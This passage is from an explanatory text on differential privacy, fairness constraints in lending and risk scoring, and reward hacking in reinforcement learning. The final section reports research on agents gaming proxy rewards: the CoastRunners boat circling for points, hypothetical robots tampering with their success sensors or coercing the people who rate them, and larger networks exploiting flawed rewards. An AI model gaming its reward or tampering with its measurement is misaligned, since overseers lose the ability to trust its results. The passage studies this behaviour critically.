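Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the result of a computation. Let *M* be a procedure that involves some randomness, such as training a model, and let *d* and *d*′ be two datasets that differ in one record. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results *S*:

Pr[*M*(*d*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*d*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

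Epsilon (ε) limits how much more likely a result can become when one record changes. Delta (δ) is an allowance for exceeding that limit. A procedure that published someone's full record with probability δ could still satisfy the definition of differential privacy, so designers have to make δ tiny.

If δ is negligible, ε also limits what an attacker can learn. Suppose the attacker initially thinks a record is as likely to be in the data as not.

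| ε | Largest ratio (e^ε) | Greatest certainty the attacker can reach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% |
| 1.1 | 3 | 75% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |

The limit applies to every attack, including those not yet invented. It also holds after any later processing that does not use the original records, so further training on harmless facts, as in Zhang and Mireshghallah's experiment, could not weaken it.

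*Randomised response*, a method for asking embarrassing questions in surveys, is a simple example. Each person secretly tosses a coin. On heads they answer truthfully, and on tails they toss again and say "yes" for heads or "no" for tails. Someone whose true answer is yes therefore says "yes" with probability 3/4, and someone whose true answer is no says it with probability 1/4. Anyone who says "yes" can plausibly attribute the answer to the coin. The ratio of the two probabilities is 3, so ε is ln 3, about 1.1, and δ is 0.

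The survey can still estimate the share of the group whose true answer is yes. If that share is *p*, the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + *p*/2. When 40% say "yes", the estimate of *p* is therefore 30%.

Randomised response makes the estimate less precise. With *n* people, direct and honest answers would give an estimate with a variance of 0.3 × 0.7/*n*, or 0.21/*n*. Randomised response gives 4 × 0.4 × 0.6/*n*, or 0.96/*n*, which is about 4.6 times as large. A survey of 1,000 people would have a standard error of 3.1 percentage points instead of 1.4, and it would need about 4,600 people to be as precise as 1,000 direct answers. Repeating the question also weakens privacy. If the same people answer again with fresh coins, the largest ratio rises to 9 and ε doubles.

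### Training with clipped gradients and noise

The usual way to train a neural network with differential privacy is to add noise during training:

1. Draw a random batch of examples.
2. For each example separately, calculate the *gradient*, which describes how to change the model's weights to reduce the error on that example.
3. Clip any gradient longer than a fixed limit by shrinking it to that limit. No single example can then move the model very far.
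4. Add the clipped gradients together, and add random noise in proportion to the limit.
5. Divide by the batch size, update the model, and add the privacy cost of this step to a running total.

The noise hides any single example's contribution, while patterns shared by many examples add up and remain visible. This works best with very large batches.

*VaultGemma* (Google's VaultGemma Team, 2025) used this method to train a billion-parameter language model from scratch. Each update combined about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, and the finished model had an ε of at most 2. The team tested it on about a million samples of its training text and detected no memorisation, even counting near-copies. Every earlier Gemma model they tested had memorised a detectable amount.

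The private model was much less capable than Gemma 3 1B, which the team treat as its non-private counterpart. The table compares their percentage scores with those of an older model.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

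The VaultGemma team estimates that private training in 2025 produced models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. VaultGemma scored about a quarter lower than Gemma 3 on school science and nearly three-quarters lower on general knowledge. Privacy may not explain the whole gap, because Gemma 3 also had a newer design and training recipe. But the larger drop on general knowledge is what one would expect from private training if those questions depend more on facts that appear only a few times in the training data.

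### From privacy to false statements

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* that private models tend to make up false facts rather than leave out rare ones they don't know. The researchers asked models to write encyclopaedia articles, split the articles into individual claims and used another language model to check each claim against Wikipedia. On science topics, 39.5% of claims by VaultGemma, a private model, were correct, compared with 50.4% for the non-private Gemma 3 1B. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although it was trained before the Wikipedia articles existed.

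The researchers also adapted GPT-J to new articles about AI. The share of its claims that were correct fell from 37.7% without privacy to 31.6% with an ε of 8. Human judges also found more unsupported claims in a sample from a model with a looser ε of 16 than in the non-private model's articles.

A likely reason is that the noise spreads the model's probability over more possible next words, including wrong ones. In a small test, GPT-2 learned none of the invented facts at an ε of 13 or below, even when each fact appeared 60 times in every pass through the data. Real training runs use far more data, which helps dilute the noise, so this threshold may not apply to them.

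Developers could easily miss the damage. By the standard measure, the private versions of GPT-J often predicted the text of the science articles better than the non-private version did, yet they made more false statements about the same topics. An objective that covers only prediction and privacy leaves out truthfulness, so adding a privacy constraint can make a model less truthful.

### Small groups lose the most accuracy

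Private training also reduces accuracy more for some people than for others. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) trained a model to recognise handwritten digits after cutting the number of 8s to 500 and leaving about 6,000 of each other digit. Without differential privacy, the model correctly recognised 97% of 8s and 99% of 2s. With differential privacy at an ε of about 6.2, it recognised 77% of 8s and 98% of 2s.

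*Regulation Games for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2024) describes a measure from Esipova and colleagues that compares how much accuracy each group loses to privacy. Here the loss is 20 percentage points for 8s and one point for 2s, a gap of 19 points.

Clipping and noise cause this together. A model makes larger errors on unfamiliar examples, so their gradients are longer and clipping shortens them by a larger proportion. If the limit is 1, clipping cuts a gradient of length 3 to a third of its length and one of length 12 to a twelfth. A batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s, and their shortened gradients were too few to stand out from the noise. With clipping alone or noise alone, accuracy on 8s was still 93%.

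The same pattern appeared in more consequential tasks. Private training lowered accuracy more for darker-skinned faces in gender classification and for African-American English in sentiment analysis of tweets. Each group made up less than 2% of the training data. Minimising average error favours a majority even without privacy, as the previous section showed, and private training can widen the accuracy gap between groups.

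One exception was a model that predicted the next word of Reddit posts, where private training helped users with extremely small vocabularies. These users mostly wrote emojis and special symbols, which the researchers had replaced with a single placeholder, so their posts became trivial to predict for a model biased towards the most common items. The disadvantage therefore depends on both a group's size and the complexity of its data.

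Feldman and Zhang's results help explain why the problem is hard to remove. A small group has more types that appear only once, so it loses more when a model can't memorise. Common fixes for imbalanced data, such as repeating the minority's examples or giving them extra weight, also conflict with the privacy guarantee, because they let each of those records influence the model more than the limit allows. Larger batches narrowed the gap in Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's experiments, but at a higher ε. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) and later work treat equal accuracy loss across groups as a separate goal of private training, which designers have to specify if they want it.

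### What the guarantee leaves out

Differential privacy protects whatever unit the designers choose, and that unit may not be a person. VaultGemma's guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens and treats repeated sequences as separate. Some documents could enter the training data up to seven times, and the combined ε for a sequence repeated that often could be as high as 14. That allows a ratio of about 1.2 million, which guarantees almost nothing. The same problem arises when many documents mention the same person. Reassurance about such cases comes from the memorisation tests rather than the formal guarantee.

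The guarantee also covers only the training stage that uses it. A company might adapt an ordinary language model to patient records with differential privacy and call the result private. The records would be protected, but the VaultGemma Team point out that the model could still reproduce personal details it had memorised in earlier training.

Even perfect protection for every record would leave people exposed to inferences from general patterns. Shokri and colleagues give the example of a model that finds a strong link between visible features and genetic risk of a disease. Anyone who knows the link can estimate a stranger's risk by looking at them, whether or not the stranger's data helped to train the model. No useful model can prevent this, because a useful model has to find patterns that hold for new people.

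Randomised response has the same limit. If a survey estimates that 90% of a factory's workers have used an illegal drug, the employer can now suspect every worker, including those who refused to take part, even though the coin flips protect each participant's answer.

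## Minimum requirements that block extreme unfairness

The lender that sees only a score makes the fewest mistakes by getting every decision about group A right and 20% of its decisions about group B wrong. Many people would object to this, even if they couldn't agree on what a perfectly fair lender would do. A *minimum requirement* is a constraint that rules out the worst outcomes on a value without requiring the best. For instance, the lender could reject any model with an error rate above 15% in either group.

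### Why fairness criteria conflict

Kearns and Roth wrote in 2020 that researchers had reached no broad agreement on how to define fairness, and that some of the definitions in use were incompatible. Champion (2025), in *On Values in Fairness Optimization with Machine Learning*, describes three families of statistical criteria:

- *Independence* requires the same selection rate in every group. Other names for this are demographic parity and statistical parity.
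- *Separation* requires the same error rates in every group, both among people who will repay and among people who won't.
- *Sufficiency* requires a prediction to mean the same thing in every group. If 70% of the people flagged as likely reoffenders in one group do reoffend, the figure should be 70% in the others.

When the outcome is more common in one group than in another, a system can satisfy only one of the three, except in a few degenerate cases.

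An identity that Alexandra Chouldechova published in 2017 explains the conflict between separation and sufficiency. Suppose a court uses a system that flags people who are likely to reoffend. In a group of *N* people, let *p* be the share who reoffend (the base rate), *m* the share of reoffenders the system misses, and *v* the share of flagged people who reoffend (the system's precision).

1. *pN* people reoffend, and the system flags *p*(1 − *m*)*N* of them.
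2. These people are a share *v* of everyone the system flags, so it wrongly flags *p*(1 − *m*)*N* × (1 − *v*)/*v* others.
3. Dividing by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who don't reoffend gives the false positive rate:

false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*)

If two groups have the same precision and miss rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the system never flags anyone wrongly. The table gives an example with 1,000 people in each group, a precision of 0.7 and a miss rate of 0.3.

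| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 350 | 140 |
| Wrongly flagged | 150 | 60 |
| People who don't reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 7.5% |

Someone who would not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second. To lower the first group's false positive rate to 7.5% without missing more reoffenders, the system would need 90% precision in that group, so precision would no longer be equal across the two groups.

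This conflict is behind a long dispute about the COMPAS risk score. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen describes critics who object that the score has a higher false positive rate for black offenders than for white ones. Defenders reply that only calibration matters, meaning that a given score should imply the same probability of reoffending in every group. Lippert-Rasmussen doubts this, because people don't usually think a hiring process is unfairly biased just because it lacks calibration. *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* also gives reasons to allow violations of calibration in some cases where base rates differ, but it does not conclude that equal error rates are the right criterion.

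The conflict comes from requiring measures to be equal across groups, and setting limits instead can avoid it. Suppose the court requires a false positive rate of at most 30%, a miss rate of at most 30% and a precision of at least 70% in every group. The results for both groups in the table meet these limits. A system with poor data may be unable to meet tighter limits, but they don't contradict one another, since a perfect predictor would meet them all.

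### Four ways to set a limit

Designers and regulators use several kinds of limit:

- A *cap on each group's error*, also known as bounded group loss, sets a maximum error rate that applies to every group separately.
- *Minimax fairness* makes the highest error rate of any group as low as possible.
- *Approximate parity* limits the difference between groups to a set tolerance. It can apply to error rates or to selection rates.
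- The *four-fifths rule* comes from guidelines of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. As Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) quote it in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, each race, sex or ethnic group must have a selection rate of at least 80% of the highest group's rate.

In the lender example, A makes up 90% of applicants. The table shows the most accurate single threshold under each requirement.

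| Requirement | Threshold | Error in A | Error in B | Overall error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.50 | 0% | 20% | 2% |
| Four-fifths rule | 0.50 | 0% | 20% | 2% |
| Errors within 10 points of each other | 0.45 | 5% | 15% | 6% |
| Cap of 15% | 0.45 | 5% | 15% | 6% |
| Lowest possible worst-group error | 0.40 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Here the cap prevents five wrongful refusals in B per 1,000 applicants but causes 45 bad loans to members of A. Such a large imbalance is a reason to look for better inputs, such as group membership, before accepting the trade.

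B's error rate ends at exactly 15% because lowering it further would raise the overall error. Anyone who sets a minimum requirement should expect the optimiser to only just meet it.

The four-fifths rule has no effect in this example because it compares selection rates, not error rates. Scores have the same distribution in both groups, so any single threshold selects the same share of each. The lender's perfect policy would violate the rule. With thresholds of 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B, the lender approves 50% of A and 70% of B, so A's approval rate is 71% of B's, below the required 80%. Agarwal and colleagues note the same problem with exact demographic parity.

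### A game between a learner and an auditor

Agarwal and colleagues developed a general method for training the most accurate model that meets a set of constraints. It works for demographic parity, equal error rates and many other criteria, and the same form of constraint can express a cap on each group's error. The method is a game between two procedures, a *learner* that chooses models and an *auditor* that sets a penalty for each constraint:

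1. The learner trains the model with the lowest total of error and penalties.
2. The auditor checks this model against every constraint. It raises the penalty on each constraint the model violates, and lowers the penalty on each one that the model meets with room to spare.
3. The learner trains a new model with the new penalties, and the two procedures repeat these steps.
4. The game stops when neither side could gain more than a small, preset amount by changing its choice. The result is the whole collection of models, and the system picks one at random for each decision.

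Ordinary training software can carry out the first step, because a penalty only changes how much each kind of mistake counts. A penalty of λ on B's error raises that error's weight in the lender's total from 0.1 to 0.1 + λ and leaves the weight of A's error at 0.9.

While λ is below 0.8, errors in A have more weight and the learner chooses a threshold of 0.5. This gives B an error rate of 20%, above the 15% cap, so the auditor keeps raising λ. When λ passes 0.8, errors in B have more weight and the learner switches to a threshold of 0.3, which gives B no errors. The auditor then lowers λ until the learner switches back to 0.5.

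Over many rounds, the learner uses a threshold of 0.5 three-quarters of the time and 0.3 one-quarter of the time. The average error rates are 5% in A, 15% in B and 6% overall, the same as with a fixed threshold of 0.45. But the random choice gives an applicant with a score of 0.4 a one-in-four chance of approval, while the fixed threshold would always exclude them. Designers who dislike this can search for a single model instead, which may be less accurate or slightly violate the constraints.

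Agarwal and colleagues prove that the result comes close to the lowest error possible under the constraints. The maximum number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of constraints, so adding more constraints raises it only slightly. But the fairness guarantee on new data is looser for small groups. In typical cases its margin shrinks with the square root of the number of records, so a group with 100 records has a margin ten times as wide as a group with 10,000.

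They tested the method on data about income, reoffending, bar exam results and Dutch occupations. As they tightened the constraints, error on the test data varied much less than unfairness. Nearly all the methods they compared could greatly reduce or remove the disparities with little loss of accuracy. The main exception was the Dutch data, where error rose most in relative terms.

### Meeting a constraint without achieving its purpose

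Designers can leave things out of a constraint as easily as out of an objective. Agarwal and colleagues point out that demographic parity allows a model to classify the majority accurately and the minority at random, if the selection rates match. The lender could approve the half of A who will repay and a random half of B. Both selection rates would be 50%, but half of the decisions about B would be wrong. A lender with very few records on B might come close to this without noticing.

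*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a subtler problem, in which a model looks fair to each listed group but treats some combination of them badly. For example, if people are blue or green and male or female, with all four combinations equally common, a model that accepts only blue men and green women accepts half of each group but rejects all blue women and green men.

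| Acceptance rate | Men | Women | Men and women together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blue | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Green | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Blue and green together | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The model satisfies parity by colour and by sex, yet it rejects every blue woman and every green man. A cap on each group's error has the same weakness. If half of B's members are women, a lender could keep B's error rate at 15% with a rate of 30% for the women and zero for the men. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the accuracy objective favours putting errors wherever they reduce overall accuracy least, and the cap applies only to the group's average.

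In *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) tested whether this happens with real data. They trained models to have similar false positive rates across groups defined by one attribute at a time, then searched for badly treated subgroups. On three of four datasets, these models were much less fair to subgroups than models trained to protect subgroups directly. On the fourth, which covered law students, the simpler constraints worked almost as well. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites later experiments in which several common fairness methods often met the constraints on individual attributes but substantially violated them for combinations of attributes.

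### Auditing many subgroups at once

Checking every combination of attributes soon becomes impractical. Eighteen yes-or-no attributes define more than 262,000 groups, and attributes such as income can define infinitely many. Nor can a designer protect every conceivable set of people, because any imperfect model does badly on the set of people it misclassifies. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only subgroups that a fairly simple rule can pick out from the protected attributes. They measure the unfairness to each subgroup as follows:

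unfairness = share of the population × gap in false positive rate

The share counts only subgroup members whose true outcome is negative, and the gap is the difference between the subgroup's false positive rate and the overall rate. A limit of 0.005 allows a gap of 5 percentage points when the share is 10%, but 50 points when it is 1%. Some leniency is unavoidable because nobody can measure a gap reliably from a handful of people, but it leaves very small groups with little protection.

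The audit searches for a mistreated subgroup by trying to predict the model's decisions from the protected attributes alone, looking only at people whose true outcome is negative. If a simple rule predicts these decisions better than always guessing the most common one, the model treats the people who fit the rule differently from everyone else. In the colour example, the rule "blue and male" would reveal this difference.

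Kearns and colleagues prove that auditing is as hard as a standard learning problem that is intractable in the worst case. So no efficient audit is guaranteed to find every violation, although ordinary learning methods often work well in practice.

Their training algorithm extends the learner-auditor game. In each round, the auditor searches for the subgroup with the greatest unfairness, and the learner trains a model with penalties for all the subgroups found so far. They tried it on records of 1,994 American communities. The model predicted which communities had high rates of violent crime, and the algorithm protected subgroups defined by 18 attributes, most of them about race.

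| Model | Error | Greatest unfairness found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No fairness constraint | 12% | about 0.026 |
| Intermediate constraint | 16% | below 0.005 |
| Strictest constraint | about 21% | 0 |

For a subgroup with a share of 10%, moving from the first model to the second cuts the gap from 26 percentage points to less than five. Removing the first four-fifths of the unfairness adds four points of error and removing the rest adds about five more, so excluding the worst cases adds much less error for each unit of unfairness removed than insisting on equality. But the four-point increase still means a third more mistakes, and always predicting low crime would have an error rate of only 30%. The researchers measured all the figures on the training data, so results for new communities could be worse.

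Because the audit can miss subgroups, a low figure might mean only that it missed the unfair ones. To check this, Kearns and colleagues limited the protected attributes to two and examined 400 subgroups exhaustively. At the start, 61% of these had unfairness above 0.02. After about 1,300 rounds, all were below 0.0028. The algorithm was less reliable on a dataset about income, where it had not settled after about 180,000 rounds. When it did settle, unfairness usually ended close to the limit the researchers had set.

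Around the same time, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues independently proposed *multicalibration*, which applies a similar idea to scores. Calibration requires that about 70% of people with a score of 0.7 have the predicted outcome. Multicalibration requires this within every subgroup in a large collection. If only 60% of young women with a score of 0.7 repay their loans, for example, a designer can lower their scores to 0.6 and then look for the next discrepancy. Each correction also makes the scores more accurate on average. But multicalibrated scores can still produce unequal false positive rates when base rates differ, because Chouldechova's identity continues to apply.

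### Equality by making people worse off

A model can satisfy a parity constraint by harming the better-off group. Suppose a lender's model can classify applicants in group A perfectly, but its inputs don't allow an error rate below 20% for group B. The lender can then equalise the error rates only by raising A's to 20%, for instance by reversing a random fifth of its decisions about A. This doesn't help anyone in B, and if A makes up 90% of applicants, it raises the overall error rate from 2% to 20%.

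Philosophers call this *levelling down*. A tolerance of 5 points would still require an error rate of 15% in A. A cap of 25% would require no change, because rates of 0% and 20% already satisfy it. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) credits Mittelstadt and colleagues with observing in 2023 that fairness methods often level down, and with proposing to replace parity with limits on the harm to each group.

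The four-fifths rule can cause levelling down too. The lender with perfect thresholds approves 50% of A and 70% of B. The cheapest way to comply is to raise B's threshold from 0.3 to 0.375, which lowers B's approval rate to 62.5%. The lender then wrongly refuses 7.5% of B's applicants without making anyone in A better off.

Minimax fairness doesn't require levelling down, but it doesn't always prevent it. If B's error rate cannot fall below 20%, every model with 20% error in B and at most 20% in A has the same worst-group error, so an optimiser that minimises only that error could select any of them. Champion notes that some methods of this kind do not guarantee a result on the Pareto frontier. A designer can solve this by choosing the tied model with the lowest overall error.

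*OxonFair* (2024) presents software that can impose minimum requirements. In one example, a designer maximises accuracy on photographs of skin conditions while requiring the model to find at least 70% of the real cases in every group (a *recall* of at least 70%). This requirement alone is easy to game, because a model that flags everyone has perfect recall. Adding a minimum precision makes that much harder.

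Another safeguard is to prevent any group from ending up worse off than before. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) combines equality with a baseline for each group, which makes levelling down impossible. *Yielding Fairness* (2026), a study of ranking systems, looks for policies that do not raise the level of objections in any group. But a baseline also protects unfair advantages. When a hospital programme has only 250 places, giving more to one group means giving fewer to another, so guaranteeing each group's current share would prevent any correction.

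*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) explains that switching to a different theory of justice doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. According to *sufficientarianism*, what matters is that people have enough. If a designer turns this into a rule that the same proportion of each group must have enough, lowering that proportion in every group can satisfy the rule. To prevent this, the rule has to set a minimum for the proportion.

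### Replies in defence of parity

One reply to the levelling-down objection is that equality is only one good among several, so levelling down improves matters in one respect but can still be wrong overall. *Egalitarian nonconsequentialism and the levelling down objection* (2018) calls this the standard egalitarian response and argues that it is inadequate. Even if the reply succeeds, it supports giving equality some weight in the objective, rather than imposing parity regardless of the loss to other goods.

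*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* discusses another reply, that designers can use group fairness criteria such as parity to check for structural injustice. On this view, a lender that finds error rates of 0% for A and 20% for B should ask why its inputs describe B so badly, and would have no reason to reverse correct decisions about A. This is a good use of parity, but it doesn't require making parity a constraint on training.

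Defenders can also question whether an error rate is irreducible. The lender's errors in B looked unavoidable but disappeared once it used group membership. A cap of 25% gives a lender with an error rate of 20% no reason to look for better inputs, whereas a parity requirement keeps its accuracy low until it finds them. This seems to me the strongest reply, although the members of A are worse off in the meantime.

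 A cap that becomes stricter each year would give the lender a similar incentive without deliberately harming anyone.

Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, thinks this whole debate is misdirected because the statistical properties of an algorithm have at best a "nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. In the hospital's care programme, for example, doctors influenced who enrolled after the algorithm had scored the patients. The same objection applies to minimum requirements. A cap on wrongful refusals limits how often they happen, but the harm also depends on whether applicants can borrow elsewhere or get an appeal heard.

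### Disparate-impact law in the United States

American law has its own way of policing unequal results. Under the doctrine of *disparate impact*, a policy can be illegal even if it treats everyone by the same rule and nobody intended to discriminate. Laufer and colleagues describe three steps in such a case:

1. The plaintiff shows that the policy affects groups unequally, for example because a lender approves a smaller share of women than of men.
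2. The firm can defend the policy by showing that the disparity is necessary for a legitimate business goal, such as predicting defaults accurately.
3. The plaintiff can answer by producing a less discriminatory alternative that would serve the goal equally well.

The doctrine therefore sets no fixed limit on disparities. It can allow a large one if the firm has a good reason for it and nobody can find a better policy, and it can prohibit a smaller one that was easy to avoid. The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb for the first step, but some vendors of hiring software treat it as a strict constraint, which encourages the kind of levelling down described above.

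Disparate-impact claims can arise under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act for employment, the Fair Housing Act for housing and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act for lending. In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to deprioritise enforcing the doctrine. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, and Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so workers can bring their own cases even if the government does not. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act also covers disparate impact.

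Protection against disparate impact is less secure in lending, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not mention it explicitly and it has relied heavily on a federal regulation. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from that regulation. A lender's liability therefore depends partly on which version of the regulation applies to its decisions.

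Even where the doctrine applies in full, it could miss the lender that uses a single threshold of 0.5. That lender approves exactly half of each group, but everyone it wrongly refuses is in group B. A plaintiff who compared only approval rates would find no disparity and fail at the first step. To show the harm, they would need to compare error rates among creditworthy applicants, which requires knowing whether the people the lender refused would have repaid.

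## The same pattern in reinforcement learning

A lender's model makes predictions about a fixed set of records. In *reinforcement learning*, a system called an agent acts repeatedly in an environment and learns from a score it receives. Its actions can change the environment, and sometimes the score itself, so optimisation can harm an omitted value in more ways.

### Reward, policy and return

At each step, the agent is in some *state*, such as a position on a game board, and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and gives the agent a number, the *reward*. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions. The *return* is the total reward over a whole run, often with later rewards counting for less. Training searches for a policy with the highest expected return.

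The reward is therefore the objective and the training algorithm is the optimiser. The reward doesn't constrain anything it omits, just as the lender's objective didn't constrain its treatment of different groups. Because the agent acts over many steps, a small reward it can collect repeatedly may add up to more than a large one it can earn only once. The agent's actions also affect objects that the reward doesn't mention. The agent may even be able to influence whatever computes the reward, such as a sensor or a person giving ratings.

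### The boat race

Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described the best-known example in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). They had trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. They assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race.

The agent instead found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to reach them just after they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. On average, it scored 20% higher than human players.

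The targets were a form of *reward shaping*, which means giving an agent rewards on the way to a goal so that it learns faster. DeepMind (2020) points out that shaping can change which policy is best unless it is *potential-based*. A designer can make shaping potential-based by giving every position a number, such as the percentage of the course completed, and basing the shaping reward only on changes in that number. Moving from 30% to 40% then earns ten points and moving back loses ten, so a boat that circles back to where it started earns nothing overall (ignoring any discount on later rewards). In CoastRunners, the boat kept its points when it turned back, and could earn them again.

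Potential-based shaping guards only against faults in the added reward. If the main reward depended only on finishing quickly, the agent would still crash into other boats whenever this saved time.

### Side effects and scores an agent can change

The boat failed at its task, but an agent can also do harm while succeeding, as when the box-moving robot breaks a vase that its reward leaves out. A designer who thinks of the vase can add a penalty for breaking it. But the robot might also damage a wall or short out an electrical socket, and Amodei and colleagues doubt that anyone could list every possible disruption. They expect side effects to be harmful on average, because people have often arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. For the same reason, the theorem on omitted attributes predicts a loss mainly for people who start in a good position. A later section covers general penalties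 for side effects.

An agent may also be able to raise its score without doing the task. Amodei and colleagues give several hypothetical examples with a cleaning robot. If the robot is rewarded for each mess it cleans up, it can make messes to clean up. If the designer notices that the office is cleaner when the robot uses more bleach, and so rewards bleach use, the robot can pour bleach down the drain. If the robot can reach the sensor that measures its success, it might tamper with the sensor. When a person supplies the reward, the agent has an incentive to coerce that person.

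### Nine flawed rewards and more capable agents

Pan and colleagues built nine faulty rewards across traffic control, epidemic policy, insulin treatment and the game Riverraid, and sorted the faults into three types.

| Type of fault | Example from traffic control | Cases in which true reward fell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong weights | The reward penalises lane changes too lightly | 1 of 4 |
| Wrong concept | Average speed replaces average commuting time | 3 of 4 |
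| Wrong scope | The reward counts speed only near a junction | 1 of 1 |

They mainly wanted to know what happens as agents become more capable, so they trained neural networks of different sizes. The largest was between 100 and 10,000 times the size of the smallest, depending on the task. Larger networks usually earned more proxy reward, but in the five cases in the table they earned less true reward.

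In one traffic task, the agent controlled a car joining a busy motorway, and the proxy was the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic a little. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road, which can give a higher average speed. Suppose there are 20 cars on the motorway travelling at 30 metres per second, and letting one more car in slows everyone to 28. If the extra car stops instead, the average speed is 600/21, or about 28.6. But on a three-kilometre road, the average journey would take 107 seconds if the car merged, and 124 seconds if it waited and took ten minutes in total.

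This change happened abruptly at a certain network size. Pan and colleagues call such a shift a *phase transition*, and found phase transitions in four of the five harmful cases. Someone who tested only the smaller networks would have seen a reasonable policy and no sign of the drop at larger sizes.

Increases in capability other than network size can also lower the true reward. Longer training eventually did so in one of the Riverraid tasks, where larger networks had not. Finer control over a car's acceleration lowered the true reward in the traffic task, and more testing for infections lowered it slightly in the epidemic task. Marklund and colleagues give a simpler example of how competence makes harm possible. An untrained humanoid robot falls over and lies there, while a highly capable one pursuing an arbitrary goal can rearrange its surroundings in ways nobody wants. They also note that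 most known cases of reward hacking have been benign, and that designers could usually fix the reward afterwards.

Some of the harm in these experiments depends on whose values define the true reward. In the insulin task, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the true reward was based on the patient's expected costs. Larger networks reduced the risk but used so much insulin that the treatment cost more, even after counting the savings from avoided hospital visits. Pan and colleagues chose this true reward to represent a patient with little money. A wealthier patient might have preferred the larger network's treatment.

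The proxy and the true reward were positively correlated in most of the tasks, but the agent still gamed the proxy in some of them. The correlation was usually weaker after training than near the start, so a designer who checked it early would have been too optimistic.

The researchers also tested three detectors, which looked for bad policies by measuring how far a policy's actions differed from those of a trusted one. They scored each detector by the chance that it would rank a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. The best result was 89%, but each detector fell below 60% on at least one task. Nobody could have known which detector to rely on without already knowing which policies were bad.

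### Why almost every proxy is hackable

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy's expected return while lowering the true expected return. In their cleaning robot example, the proxy could safely leave out the kitchen when all three rooms were worth 1 each, but only because the robot either cleaned a room or didn't.

Suppose instead that the robot can clean each room with any probability. At first, it cleans the attic and the bedroom each half the time, and the kitchen always. It then cleans the attic slightly more often and the kitchen much less often.

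| Chance of cleaning attic, bedroom, kitchen | Expected proxy return | Expected true return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5, 0.5, 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.6 |

The proxy rises and the true return falls, so the same proxy is now hackable.

This happens with almost any pair of different rewards because expected return is linear. Each policy has a list of *visit counts*, the expected number of times it takes each action in each state. Its expected return is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. We can therefore picture policies as points on a map, with each return increasing steadily in one direction. If the true return increases to the north and the proxy return to the north-east, a step slightly south of east raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. Such a step exists unless both returns increase in exactly the same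 direction.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if the available policies include some policy and every policy sufficiently close to it, an unhackable proxy must either rank all the available policies exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same return. This condition still holds when the agent is limited to policies that score within some margin of the best on the proxy, however small the margin. It also holds when the agent must choose the same action almost every time it is in a given state.

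A finite list of policies avoids this problem. Because there are gaps between the policies' points on the map, a designer can gradually change the true reward until two policies tie, and stop before any pair switches order. The resulting proxy treats those two policies as equal but never reverses the true reward's ranking of any pair. In a finite environment, there are only finitely many policies that always take the same action in the same state, which is why the original cleaning robot could have a safe proxy.

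Skalse and colleagues stated that such a proxy exists whenever at least two policies on the list have different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by requiring that the visit counts not all lie on one line. Along a line, a reward can only rise, fall or stay flat, so it cannot tie two policies and still distinguish others. With two policies, for example, a proxy either ranks them as the true reward does, reverses that ranking or ties them. Even when a safe proxy exists, it may not be the simple one the designer had in mind.

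The definition is also very strict. It counts a proxy as hackable if any policy has a low proxy score and a high true score, even if training would never find that policy. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a dishwashing robot that could in principle solve climate change. They stress that a hackable proxy won't necessarily lead to hacking in practice.

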